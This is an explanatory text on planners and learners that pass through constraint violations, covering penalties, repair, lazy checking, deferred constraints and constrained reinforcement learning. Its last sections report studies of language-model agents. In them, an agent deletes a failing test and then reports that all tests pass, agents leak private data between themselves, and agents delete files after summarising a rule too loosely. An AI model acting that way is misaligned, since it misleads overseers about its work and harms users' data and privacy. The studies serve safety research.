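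A planner based on a *diffusion model* learns from example paths. To make a new path, it starts with random points and removes the randomness in many small steps until the points form a sensible path. A designer who wants the path to avoid a pillar might enforce that constraint after every step. But the points are nearly random at first, and some will be on the wrong side of the pillar. Suppose the pillar stands between 2 m and 3 m along a wall and a point starts at 1.5 m. Later steps may push the point towards 3.5 m to join its neighbours, but strict enforcement stops it at 2 m, and the finished path has a jump.

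In *SafeDiffuser*, which adds safety constraints to a diffusion planner, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this a local trap. They propose versions that loosen the constraints early on. One gives the constraints slack that disappears by the last steps, and another starts with looser constraints and gradually tightens them. The point at 1.5 m can then cross the pillar while the path is still half-formed. This candidate violation does no harm as long as the constraints hold in full at the end.

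### Repair instead of a price

The results so far favour penalties, usually with some repair at the end. He, Zhou and Yao (2008) reached a different conclusion on the knapsack problem in *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, where GAs are genetic algorithms. For the firm, this problem means choosing which parcels to load on one van to earn the most, given each parcel's weight and payment.

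They compared three fixed penalties with two repairs. The penalties grew with the logarithm of the excess weight, with the excess itself, or with its square. The repairs removed parcels until the load was legal, either at random or starting with the lowest payment per kilogram. The second repair was best on all 90 randomly generated problems when the algorithm only made random changes, and on 84 when it also combined pairs of solutions. The table gives typical earnings with 500 parcels and random changes only.

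| Method | Very small van | Van that holds half the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic penalty | No legal load found | 1,491 |
| Linear penalty | 131 | 3,602 |
| Squared penalty | 157 | 3,533 |
| Remove parcels at random | 223 | 3,704 |
| Remove the worst payment per kilogram first | 491 | 5,082 |

Repair has two advantages here. It produces a legal load immediately, even when done carelessly, which helps with a very small van because nearly every random load is too heavy. It can also use knowledge of which parcels to drop. With the larger van, random repair beats the linear penalty by only 3%, while the other repair beats it by 41%, so most of that lead must come from this knowledge. He et al. also conclude that methods that use knowledge of the problem do better than general-purpose ones.

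The logarithmic penalty fails because it barely grows as the overload increases. Suppose a van holds 10 kg and there are 100 parcels, which on average pay £3 and weigh 3 kg. Loading them all earns about £300 and puts the van 290 kg over the limit. Even at the highest weight the formula allows, the penalty is only about £7. A legal load earns about £30, so the algorithm selects the load that breaks the limit most.

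An example from He and colleagues shows how much depends on the penalty. Suppose a van has 10 pallet spaces. A large crate fills all 10 and pays £110, while ten small parcels take one space and pay £1 each. The planner starts with the parcels loaded, but the best load is the crate alone. He and colleagues argue that any penalty method would struggle here, because after adding the crate it would have to remove all the parcels at once. The scores under their three penalties suggest that this isn't true of every penalty method.

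| Load | Payment | Logarithmic | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parcels | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Crate and ten parcels | 120 | 115.3 | 10 | −11,980 |
| Crate and five parcels | 115 | 111.0 | 60 | −2,910 |
| Crate | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

With the linear penalty, adding the crate leaves the score unchanged, and each parcel removed after that raises it by 10. A search that accepts ties can therefore reach the best load by adding the crate and then removing parcels one at a time. With the squared penalty, adding the crate lowers the score sharply, so the search stays with the small parcels. With the logarithmic penalty, the search loads everything and removes nothing.

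Even the linear price can be too low when the choices come in whole units. In another of their examples, a van holds 2.5 kg, and there are five parcels that each weigh 1 kg and earn £1. At a price of £1 per excess kilogram, two parcels score £2, but three score £2.50 after a 50p penalty, so the overloaded van scores better. Preventing this takes a price above £2 per kilogram, because the smallest possible overload is half a kilogram and its penalty has to exceed the £1 earned by the extra parcel.

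He and colleagues acknowledge that some of these failures come from using a fixed penalty. They didn't test a self-adjusting penalty like Vidal's, or a penalty method that also used information about which parcels pay best. Their repair method also relies on leaving parcels behind, which a route planner can't do. The comparison supports repair when a quick and sensible repair method exists, as it does for loading a single van.

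### Plans that are usable at any moment

Another weakness of penalty methods is that their intermediate answers may be unusable. If the planner has found only overloaded routes by the time the depot starts loading at 6:00, the drivers have no usable routes.

A method that approaches the limit from the inside avoids this. For the cooling unit, a *barrier method* minimises

$$x^2 - \tau \ln(x - 1),$$

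where the second term becomes infinitely large as *x* comes down to 1. The minimum is at $x = (1 + \sqrt{1 + 2\tau})/2$. As τ shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, *x* goes from 1.37 to 1.05 to 1.005, and the fuel cost falls from £1.87 an hour to £1.10 to £1.01. Each of these answers keeps the food cold. Someone who stops early pays for some wasted fuel, whereas someone who stops the quadratic penalty early gets warm food.

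RRT\*, a robot planner that Karaman and Frazzoli introduced in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (2011), has a similar property. It builds a tree of short movements, adding only collision-free ones. Once the tree reaches the goal, the robot has a path it can use, and the planner uses any remaining time to shorten it.

Both methods need time to find their first feasible answer. The barrier method must start with *x* above 1, which is easy for a cooling unit but may be very hard for routes with tight delivery windows. The firm can stop a permissive planner at any time if the planner starts with a feasible solution and saves the best feasible one it finds. For example, the firm could give it a simple set of legal routes at midnight and let it search through overloads until 6:00. The drivers would then get routes at least as good as the simple ones. However, the firm gives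 up any assurance that more time brings steady improvement, since the planner may spend hours among infeasible candidates.

An MPC controller may have only a fraction of a second to compute each plan, and a solver that runs out of time can return a plan with more slack than necessary. A method whose intermediate answers are all safe to use is therefore more valuable when the deadline is shorter.

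### Finding out what went wrong

When a search ends with an infeasible plan, the firm can drop the objective and minimise the violation, starting from that plan. If the violation falls to zero, a feasible plan was reachable and the price on violation was too low. For example, the cooling unit at ρ = 1 stops at half power, but it would go straight to full power if fuel were free.

The remedy is usually to raise the penalty weight or let it rise with the remaining violation. But the shape of the penalty may also be wrong. In the crate example, multiplying the weight inside the logarithm by 100 still leaves the overloaded van with a score of 110.7, just above the crate's 110. A linear penalty works at the original weight.

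A penalty that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low, because the plans it produces are feasible. One sign is that the permissive planner rarely visits an infeasible candidate and ends with the same routes as a planner that stays feasible. The firm can then lower the penalty or, in a program like Vidal's, lower the target share of feasible solutions. In continuous problems, the sign is slow progress, because a high penalty forces the optimiser to take small steps. With the quadratic penalty on the cooling unit, an optimiser that follows the slope becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2/(2+μ), which is 0.17 at μ = 10 and 0.000002 at μ = 1,000,000. The augmented Lagrangian method lets the firm keep μ moderate and still get close to the constraint limit.

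If neither raising the penalty weight tenfold nor minimising the violation alone reduces the violation, the search is probably in an infeasible local minimum, as in the example of the arm between the crates. It then needs a different starting point or larger moves.

| Failure | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Price too low | The result is infeasible, but minimising the violation alone fixes it | Raise the price, switch to a linear penalty, or repair at the end |
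| Price too high | The search stays inside the limits and finds nothing new, or takes tiny steps | Lower the price, or use an augmented Lagrangian |
| Infeasible local minimum | The violation doesn't change however high the price goes | Start elsewhere, run several starts at once, or allow larger moves |

If searches from many different starting points all fail to find a feasible plan, there may not be one. Failed searches can't prove this, but by then adding a van or moving a delivery to the next day may be cheaper than more computing.

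## Checking a plan that passed through violations

When a search has gone through overloaded routes, the firm can't assume that the routes it ends with are legal. Somebody has to check them, and the check can cover more or less of the trip:

- An *end check* looks only at the final result, such as the load when the van gets home.
- A *plan check* looks at every state that the plan will visit, according to the planner's model.
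- A *live check* looks at every state that the real van reaches, for example with a scale under the cargo floor.

The chosen route may need all of these, but the candidates that the search rejected need none, because nobody will drive them. The hotel van from earlier passes an end check because it returns with 800 kg, but it fails a plan check because it carries 1,300 kg along the way.

The right check depends on which permission the firm has given.

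| Permission | Check | What the checker has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Plan check, then live check | The current state |
| At the end | End check | For restore constraints, what was true at the start |
| Within *k* steps | Plan check, then live check | Steps since the current violation began |
| Total budget | Plan check, then live check | Total time outside the limit so far |
| Least possible | Plan check on every plan it compares | The violation in each plan |

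A plan check can prevent a violation, but it is only as accurate as the model. A live check uses real measurements but may find the overload when the van is already on the road, so most rows need both. An end check can also happen twice, first on the predicted final state and then on the real one, as when someone walks out to see whether the driver closed the gate.

### When checking late saves time

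A planner that stays feasible checks every candidate as it goes. A relaxed planner can search first and check only a few finalists. Let $c_s$ be the time it takes to produce and score one candidate, $c_v$ the time to check one state, and $L$ the number of states in a plan. If the feasible-only planner goes through $N_f$ candidates, its search takes

$$N_f (c_s + L c_v).$$

If the relaxed planner goes through $N_r$ candidates and checks $K$ finalists, its search takes

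$$N_r c_s + K L c_v + \text{repair}.$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that $c_s$ is 1 ms, $c_v$ is 0.1 ms, $L$ is 100, $N_f$ is 1,000, $K$ is 50, and repair takes no time. The feasible-only planner takes 11 seconds. The relaxed planner takes half a second for its finalists plus 1 ms per candidate, so it finishes sooner if it examines fewer than 10,500 candidates, which is about ten times as many as the feasible-only planner examines.

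That margin is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Change | Feasible-only time | Relaxed planner wins below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | 10,500 candidates |
| Repair takes 100 ms per finalist | 11 s | 5,500 candidates |
| Nine in ten feasible-only candidates fail at the tenth state, and the check stops there | 2.9 s | 2,400 candidates |
| Checking a state takes 500 times less | 1.02 s | 1,019 candidates |

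The time a relaxed planner saves is useful only if at least one of its finalists passes the check. If each of the 50 finalists independently has a 10% chance of passing, all 50 fail about 0.5% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, all 50 fail about 61% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the relaxed planner ignores the constraint that is slow to check until the end. A planner that uses penalties can't do that, because it has to measure a violation to set the penalty. Vidal's routing program adds up the load of every candidate, which is quick for a weight limit. If the constraint is that the boxes physically fit in the van, a penalty saves no checking unless the planner can estimate the fit quickly.

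Checking early isn't always slow, either. Weld and Etzioni give the time for testing a new action against a dont-disturb constraint as $O(ec)$, where $e$ is the number of basic facts that the action changes and $c$ is the number of basic statements in the constraint. The time grows at most in proportion to their product, so an action with 5 effects and a constraint with 40 statements would need roughly 200 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

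If the test finds a threat, responding to it takes extra time. Refusing the action takes constant time, while checking whether the effect was already true takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. Even if each test is fast, the search can be slow, because $O(ec)$ leaves out the number of plans the planner goes through, which Weld and Etzioni found harder to estimate. Refusing actions leaves fewer options at each step, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to look much deeper for a safe plan or to search forever. The other responses can add new subgoals, such as switching off an alarm, which also need planning.

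### Lazy collision checking

Robot motion planning is the standard example of a check that takes a lot of computation. The planner often works on a *roadmap*, a network whose points are positions of the robot's arm and whose links, or *edges*, are short movements between them. Finding a path through the network is easy, but checking whether a single movement hits anything requires computing the shape of the whole arm at many positions along the way.

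A planner can put this off. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016), in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations*, describe a method called LazySP, for "lazy shortest path":

1. Assume that every unchecked movement is free of collisions, and give it an optimistic length, such as the straight-line distance.
2. Find the shortest path under these assumptions.
3. If the planner has already checked every movement on that path, return it.
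4. Otherwise, check at least one of the unchecked movements, record its true length (infinite if it hits something), and go back to step 2.

Suppose the depot's arm can reach a shelf by three separate paths of ten movements each, and the third movement on the shortest path hits a crate. A planner that checks each path from its start makes three checks on the shortest path and ten on the next, then returns that path without checking the last one. Checking the whole roadmap would have taken thirty checks.

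The path returned is still the shortest on the roadmap. Optimistic lengths never exceed true lengths, so if a fully checked path is the shortest under the optimistic lengths, no other path can be shorter.

The planner has to record which movements it has checked and the result of each check. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) describes this record as two sets, one of valid edges and one of invalid edges. The record goes out of date if someone moves the crate.

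Dellin and Srinivasa tested several ways of choosing what to check. A home robot had three tasks: reach for a mug, carry it to a bin, and return its arm to the starting position. They ran each task on 50 random roadmaps, each with between 23,404 and 28,109 edges. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Which movements the planner checks next | Movements checked | Total time |
|---|---|---|
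| All those leaving the next position, as in the classic A\* search | 949 | 270 s |
| The first unchecked one on the path | 64 | 5.9 s |
| The first and the last in turn | 55 | 6.0 s |
| The one that the most short paths are likely to share | 48 | 5.8 s |
| The one most likely to be on the best path, estimated from 1,000 random samples | 57 | 3,402 s |

Lazy checking cut the number of checks by a factor of about 15 to 20 and usually cut the time by a factor of about 45. The fourth row excludes some preparation that the planner can do once per roadmap. The planner in the last row checked few movements but spent nearly an hour per problem deciding which ones to check.

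Haghtalab, Mackenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning*, proved that, in a probabilistic model, the number of checks these methods need is asymptotically optimal in the worst case. That result counts only checks. Each time a lazy planner finds a collision, it also has to rework the part of its search that relied on the blocked movement. Mandalika, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Lazy Search for Robot Motion Planning*, counted both costs:

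$$\text{planning time} \approx c_e \times \text{edges checked} + c_r \times \text{points rerouted}.$$

On 100 simulated mazes, the best time to check edges was between the earliest and latest possible. A LazySP planner typically checked about 308 edges but rerouted points nearly 38,000 times. Mandalika and colleagues' alternative uses past experience to estimate how likely each edge is to be free, and pauses the search to check edges when the current path has at most a 1% chance of being free. It checked about 353 edges, rerouted points about 3,200 times, and took roughly a quarter of the planning time. Mandalika and colleagues calculated these times from how long each operation takes in a robot-arm problem, because checks in a flat maze are fast.

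Better use of hardware has also reduced the time that postponing checks can save. In *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) used instructions that let an ordinary processor work on several numbers at once. Their program can test eight positions spread along a movement in the time it takes to test one, so it tends to find a collision early. They report planning more than 500 times faster than the previous state of the art, with a median of 40 microseconds for an arm with seven joints. If checks become that fast, the firm is in the last row of the break-even table, where postponing them saves almost nothing.

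Collision detection is still the bottleneck in many motion planning settings, according to *Serialized Red-Green-Gray* (2026). *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), which covers planning for several robots at once, names lazy validation as its most important speed-up.

### Deferred constraints and open objects

Databases, by contrast, postpone checks because some sets of changes violate a constraint partway through, whatever their order. Suppose the firm's database requires each loading bay to hold at most one van. Van A is in bay 1, van B is in bay 2, and the dispatcher wants to swap them. Whichever record the program changes first, both vans are briefly recorded in the same bay.

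SQL, the standard database language, lets a designer declare a constraint *deferrable*. The program groups its changes into a *transaction*, and the database checks a deferred constraint only at the *commit*, when the changes become permanent and visible to others. If the check fails, the database undoes the whole transaction, so it must keep a list of pending checks and enough information to reverse every change. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can defer a rule against duplicates but not a rule that a field must have a value.

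A deferred check can make mistakes harder to trace. If the tenth of fifty changes puts two vans in one bay, the error appears at the commit, and the programmer has to work out which change caused it.

Another approach, used in program verification, is to mark explicitly in the program that a condition may be false. An *invariant* is a condition that a piece of data should normally satisfy. For example, a van's record might contain a list of parcels and their total weight, with the invariant that the total matches the list. Adding a parcel requires changing both the list and the total, and the invariant is false between the two changes.

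Barnett, DeLine and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of Object-Oriented Programs with Invariants*, introduced two commands for this. *Unpack* marks a record as open, and a program may change the record's fields only while it is open. *Pack* requires the invariant to hold and then marks the record as closed. To add a parcel, the program unpacks the van, extends the list, updates the total and packs the van again. These markers support the guarantee that, at every moment, each record either is open or satisfies its invariant.

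Other parts of the program can then require a closed record. If the routine that prints the van's load for the driver had this requirement, the verifier would reject any program that might call it halfway through an update. The markers also cover ownership. If the parcel list belongs to the van, a program has to unpack the van before it can unpack the list, so no routine can change the list while the van is closed.

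The verifier tries to prove all this before the program runs, so the checks don't slow the finished program. But the programmer has to write the invariants and mark every place where the program is allowed to break them.

### How a late check can fail

A database that defers a check controls everything that happens before the commit. A firm with vans on the road does not.

The run may stop halfway. If an agent uncompresses a mail file, prints it and crashes, the file stays uncompressed, which does little harm. If the hotel van breaks down on a hill with 1,300 kg on board, it stays overloaded, even though the plan would have brought the load down to 800 kg two stops later. Weld and Etzioni assume in their planner that each action is indivisible, but even then a plan can stop between two actions. When checking the plan, the firm can ask, for each state, whether it could accept the plan stopping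 there. This is close to Chrpa and colleagues' idea of a safe state, where the agent can safely do nothing.

Somebody else may also see or use the intermediate state. If a gate is open for five minutes, a thief can enter during that time. Databases normally hide unfinished changes from other users, but only within the database. If the program emails the drivers their new bays before the commit and the commit then fails, the database restores the old bays but can't recall the emails.

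The model may also be wrong. Suppose the plan has a shop handing over 100 kg, but the staff bring out 500. The plan passed its check, and even checking every state in the model would not have revealed the overload. A scale in the van would detect it, but only after the parcels are on board. It's better to weigh each pickup before loading it, so that the live check tests the next action. For conditions that change gradually, such as the temperature of chilled food, the firm can set the alarm at 4°C instead of 5°C to give the driver time to react.

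Finally, the harm may leave no trace in the end state. Once the note with the alarm code is gone from the gate and the parcels have arrived, a check of that state finds nothing wrong. Two recent studies of language models give an idea of how often this happens.

### Valid plans that cause harm

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models that plan for robots avoid dangers nobody has pointed out to them. Its benchmark, *DESPITE*, contains 12,279 tasks based on household planning problems, social norms and hospital injury records.

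One task is based on a report of a ten-year-old who cut a finger on a knife. In the robot version, a cleaning robot has to throw away a knife left on a cluttered kitchen counter. It can do this in four actions: go to the counter, grasp the knife by the blade, go to the bin, and drop the knife in. The safe plan has five because the robot locates the handle before grasping the knife there. Both plans end with the knife in the bin, so we can't distinguish them by checking only whether the robot reached the goal.

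Zhang and colleagues solve this with a danger counter $d$ that starts at zero. Some actions have a danger condition, such as "the knife is sharp and the counter is cluttered". After each action $a_i$, the checker computes

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta & \text{if the danger condition of } a_i \text{ held just before it} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where δ is the amount of danger that the action adds. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the counter is still zero at the end. The counter carries the history of the plan into its last state, so an end check can do the work of a plan check.

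This works only if the counter can't go back down. Zhang and colleagues note that their method could also handle actions that reduce danger, such as cleaning up a spill. A plan could then include a spill and its cleanup and still finish with the counter at zero. That suits a restore constraint, but a firm that wants to rule out spills needs a counter that never falls.

The models were given the facts of each situation, including the sharp knife and the clutter, but not the danger conditions or the counter. Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on the 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models, including two of the 23, had found hardest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to give a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but just over 28% of its answers were valid plans that triggered a danger. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest, yet nearly one in five of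 its valid plans was dangerous, compared with more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Among the 18 open models, the share of valid plans rose by 26.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The share of plans that avoided the danger, whether or not the robot could carry them out, rose by only 4.5 points.

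In everyday use, the share of dangerous plans could be higher or lower than in these tests. The tasks were hard by design, and the tests date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. The models also had to recognise each danger for themselves, so a firm that wrote "never grasp a blade" into its instructions might get safer plans. But the task descriptions were unusually tidy. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. The results are still strong evidence that a valid plan from a language model needs a safety check.

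A separate program can do that checking. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, a 2024 paper, a language model writes a plan for a driving robot to turn right at a junction. The researchers convert the plan into an automaton, a diagram of states and the possible moves between them, and verify it against a written safety rule before the robot moves. This gives a mathematical guarantee that the plan follows that rule, but it doesn't help with dangers nobody wrote down. Live checks can miss such dangers too. Zhang and colleagues found that models had particular trouble recognising social dangers, such as breaches of privacy, and pointed out that no sensor detects these as one might detect a collision or a spill.

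### Forbidden steps behind an acceptable answer

When several language-model agents share a task, they send each other messages, write to a shared memory and call other programs, and the user never sees much of this activity. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "constraint drift" for when a safety constraint loses its force along the way. One of their examples is a coding agent that breaks a rule by deleting a failing test and then truthfully reports that all tests pass.

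To measure how much a check of only the final answer misses, one study replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in healthcare, finance, law and business. It replayed them with no filter, with a filter on the final answer, and with a filter on every transfer of information. The table shows the percentage of runs that leaked private information through each channel.

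| Filter | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

With the filter on the final answer, someone who read only the answers would find a leak in about one run in 34, even though more than two thirds of the runs had leaked something internally. The harm depends on who can read the internal channels. A message between two agents on the firm's own computer may do little harm, but the same message to an agent that another company runs may be a serious breach.

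The third row is less certain than the second because Li and colleagues edited recordings. No agent had to continue without the information the filter removed, and a live system might have failed at its task or found another way to get the data. Filtering can also remove permitted information. In a follow-up test on the same recordings, the strictest policy removed all of it from the final answers, while the best policy kept all of it and had a forbidden exposure rate of 1.7%.

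Even checking every step fails if the check uses the wrong constraint. Agents often summarise their instructions to save space, and Li and colleagues describe how a ban on deleting files outside one folder could turn into "clean up irrelevant files". An agent that checks its actions against that summary would then delete files outside the folder and find no violation.

Li and colleagues propose storing each constraint outside the conversation, with a version number and a digital signature. Before an important action, a separate program compares the action's expected effects with the current version of the constraint, checks that the agent has the authority to act, blocks the action if anything fails, and logs the decision. The guarantee holds only if every important action goes through this program and the program predicts all of the action's effects. If it can't predict them, they recommend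 a sandbox or a human decision. They accept that heavy checks on everything could make such systems too slow to use, so they would reserve these checks for steps such as deleting files, sending data outside the company or changing live settings.

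## Choosing a violation limit for a system that learns

The firm can check a planned load with a sum, but it can't calculate how fast the food in a chilled van will warm up on a new route. Suppose a learning system chooses the order of the stops, the power of the cooling unit and how long the doors stay open. Because it learns on real deliveries, its violations are executed ones, and the firm has to decide in advance how much violation to accept.

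In this example, an episode is one van's working day, and the cost is the number of minutes the food spends above 5°C. The limit is five minutes a day. Each day has 20 stops, and the food is above 5°C for at most one minute per stop, so the highest possible daily cost is 20 minutes.

### Four requirements

Let $c_{k,h}$ be the number of warm minutes at stop *h* on day *k*, and let $C_k$ be the expected total for day *k* under the van's policy that day. The firm could impose any of four requirements over *K* days.

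| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safe at every step | $c_{k,h} \le \ell$ for every day and every stop |
| Safe in every episode | $C_k \le b$ for every day |
| Bounded hard violation | $\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, C_k - b) \le B$ |
| Bounded cancelling violation | $\max\left(0,\, \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - b)\right) \le B$ |

Here ℓ is the limit for a single stop, *b* is the daily limit of five minutes, and *B* is a budget for the whole learning period.

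Suppose the limit is 5 minutes and the expected costs on four days are 8, 2, 8 and 2 minutes. The differences from the limit are +3, −3, +3 and −3. They add up to zero, so the cancelling violation is 0. The hard violation includes only the two days over the limit, so it is 6. Those two days also break the requirement to be safe in every episode.

The daily totals don't determine whether every step was safe. With a limit of half a minute per stop, a day with eight warm minutes spread evenly over 20 stops passes, while a day with two warm minutes from two long stops fails. Step limits can also be stricter than the problem needs. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

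Cancelling suits costs that offset each other, such as overtime pay against a monthly budget. It doesn't suit food that arrives too warm, because keeping Tuesday's delivery cold doesn't help the customer who got Monday's. A bound on the hard violation also limits the number of bad days. If the total is at most *B*, then at most *B*/ε days can exceed the limit by ε or more. In the example, this gives 6/3 = 2 days, which matches the actual number. A bound on the cancelling violation doesn't limit the number of bad days, since the violation can be zero even if every other day is bad.

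Researchers usually let *B* grow with the number of episodes and ask how fast it grows. If it grows like √*K*, the total over 10,000 days is on the order of 100 minutes, or 0.01 minutes a day on average. Such growth is *sublinear*, meaning the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The same term applies to *regret*, the reward the learner loses compared with the best safe policy.

Even the stricter daily requirements limit only the expected cost $C_k$, so a policy can meet them and still have some very bad days, as with the earlier budget for overloaded trips. The same is true of all the guarantees in the rest of this section. A firm that cares about each day's actual total has to build that into the cost, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to any day with more than five warm minutes and setting the limit at 0.01. The learner then has to include the day's warm minutes so far in the state.

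### Why the standard method oscillates

Many learning systems for constrained problems use a *primal-dual* method. It puts a price λ on the cost, like the multiplier for the cooling unit earlier, and alternates between changing the policy and changing the price:

1. Score policies by their reward minus λ times their cost, and move the current policy towards a better score.
2. Run the policy for one episode.
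3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it go below zero.

With a step size η, the third step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C_k - b)\right).$$

To see why this can go wrong, suppose the vans have only two routines. The fast one earns £100 a day and causes eight warm minutes. The careful one earns £40 and causes two. The price starts at zero, and η is £4 per minute.

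| Day | Price per warm minute | Fast routine's score | Careful routine's score | Choice | Warm minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | 100 | 40 | Fast | 8 |
| 2 | £12 | 4 | 16 | Careful | 2 |
| 3 | £0 | 100 | 40 | Fast | 8 |
| 4 | £12 | 4 | 16 | Careful | 2 |

The two routines score equally at a price of £10. Below that price, the fast routine scores higher and the price rises. Above it, the careful routine scores higher and the price falls, so the van keeps switching between them forever. Over a long period it averages five warm minutes and earns £70 a day, the most it can earn at that average. The cancelling violation never exceeds three minutes, but the hard violation reaches 1,500 minutes after 1,000 days.

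A smaller step doesn't help. At £1 per minute, the price takes four days to pass £10, all of them with the fast routine, and then the alternation begins as before. (In this example the policy jumps straight to the best routine at the current price. A primal-dual method usually shifts its probabilities gradually, which makes the swings smoother without stopping them.)

This behaviour left a gap in the theory. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) showed that their methods based on linear programming had sublinear hard violation. For the methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, they could bound only the cancelling violation, and they left open whether any method of that type could do better. The question matters in practice because linear programs become slow when there are many states and actions, and most modern safe learning systems use primal-dual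 methods instead.

### Damping the swings

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method. They made two changes, both controlled by a small number τ.

The first change adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's score. In each state, the method updates the probability of each action by

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a) \, \exp\left(\eta\, Q(a)\right),$$

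where $Q(a)$ is the estimated future reward after action *a*, minus the price of its future cost, plus a bonus that is larger for actions the policy rarely chooses. The bonus discourages the policy from swinging all the way to one routine.

The second change makes the price leak away a little in each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,(C_k - b)\right).$$

(The method also caps the price.) With both changes, the price and the policy settle near a single point instead of circling it. However, the leak leaves the policy over the limit by τλ, because the price stops moving only when the leak, ητλ, equals the push from the excess, η(*C* − *b*). For the two routines, the price settles close to £10, so the policy averages about 5.3 warm minutes with τ = 0.03 and about 5.1 with τ = 0.01. A smaller τ brings the policy closer to the limit but damps the swings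 more slowly. Müller and colleagues therefore choose τ according to the number of episodes, so that the excess shrinks in longer runs.

They prove that both the regret and the hard violation grow no faster than about

$$K^{0.93}.$$

This is sublinear, so the share of days on which the policy is over the limit by any fixed amount shrinks towards zero. But halving the guaranteed average excess takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √*K* guarantee. Müller and colleagues say that their parameter settings are overly pessimistic, and they leave open how close to √*K* further work can bring the guarantee.

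They also ran a small experiment on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward conflict with the constraint, because otherwise both are easy to satisfy and nothing oscillates. The standard primal-dual method kept breaking the constraint throughout, while the damped version's oscillations died down. Changing the standard method's learning rate changed how fast it oscillated but not how far. The standard method scored better than the damped one on the cancelling measure, so someone who looked only at that measure would have picked the wrong method. The researchers tuned τ and η by trial, because the values from the proof need many episodes to show any benefit. The experiment shows that the problem occurs and that damping can fix it, but a delivery firm would need far more than five states.

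*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier partial answer, using an augmented Lagrangian to reach a hard violation of order √*K*. Its method solves a harder optimisation problem in each episode. It must also be given a policy that stays strictly below the limit, along with that policy's margin, and it runs the policy for a while before trying anything else. The 2024 method only needs such a policy to exist.

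### What a strict result costs

If the firm cares more about the final policy than about the learning period, it has to decide whether that policy may go slightly over the limit. This decision affects how long learning takes.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare the two options. In both, the returned policy has to earn within ε of the best safe policy. Under *relaxed feasibility* it may exceed the limit by up to ε, and under *strict feasibility* it may not exceed the limit at all. Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an episode, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of learning episodes are

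$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2}.$$

ζ is the *Slater constant*, the limit minus the amount of violation under the safest possible policy. If the safest way to run the vans causes three warm minutes a day and the limit is five, ζ is 2.

The strict version needs $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes. With *H* = 20 and ζ = 2, that is 100 times as many. If the safest policy caused 4.5 warm minutes, ζ would be 0.5 and the ratio would be 1,600.

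The ratio comes from how accurately the learner has to aim. Its estimates always contain some error, so to be sure of staying under the limit it has to aim below it, by some amount Δ. Aiming lower costs reward. A simple way to reduce the average cost by Δ is to use the safest policy on a share Δ/ζ of days, and since a day's reward is at most *H*, this loses at most *H*Δ/ζ. To keep the loss within ε/2, the algorithm sets

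$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\,\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

For the vans, with ε = 1, Δ is 0.05, so the learner aims for 4.95 minutes and its estimates must be accurate to within a few hundredths of a minute. Under relaxed feasibility, it aims for 5.5 minutes and its estimates may be off by half a minute. The number of episodes grows with the square of the required accuracy, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many episodes.

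The relaxed figure matches a known lower bound for learning with no constraint at all, so a limit adds almost nothing to the figure for a firm that accepts a small excess. The strict figure matches a lower bound for learners that can sample any state and action, which is easier than learning by driving around. A better algorithm can't reduce either figure by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But these are worst-case results for problems with a single constraint, where the learner can list all the states, and a firm's problem may be easier.

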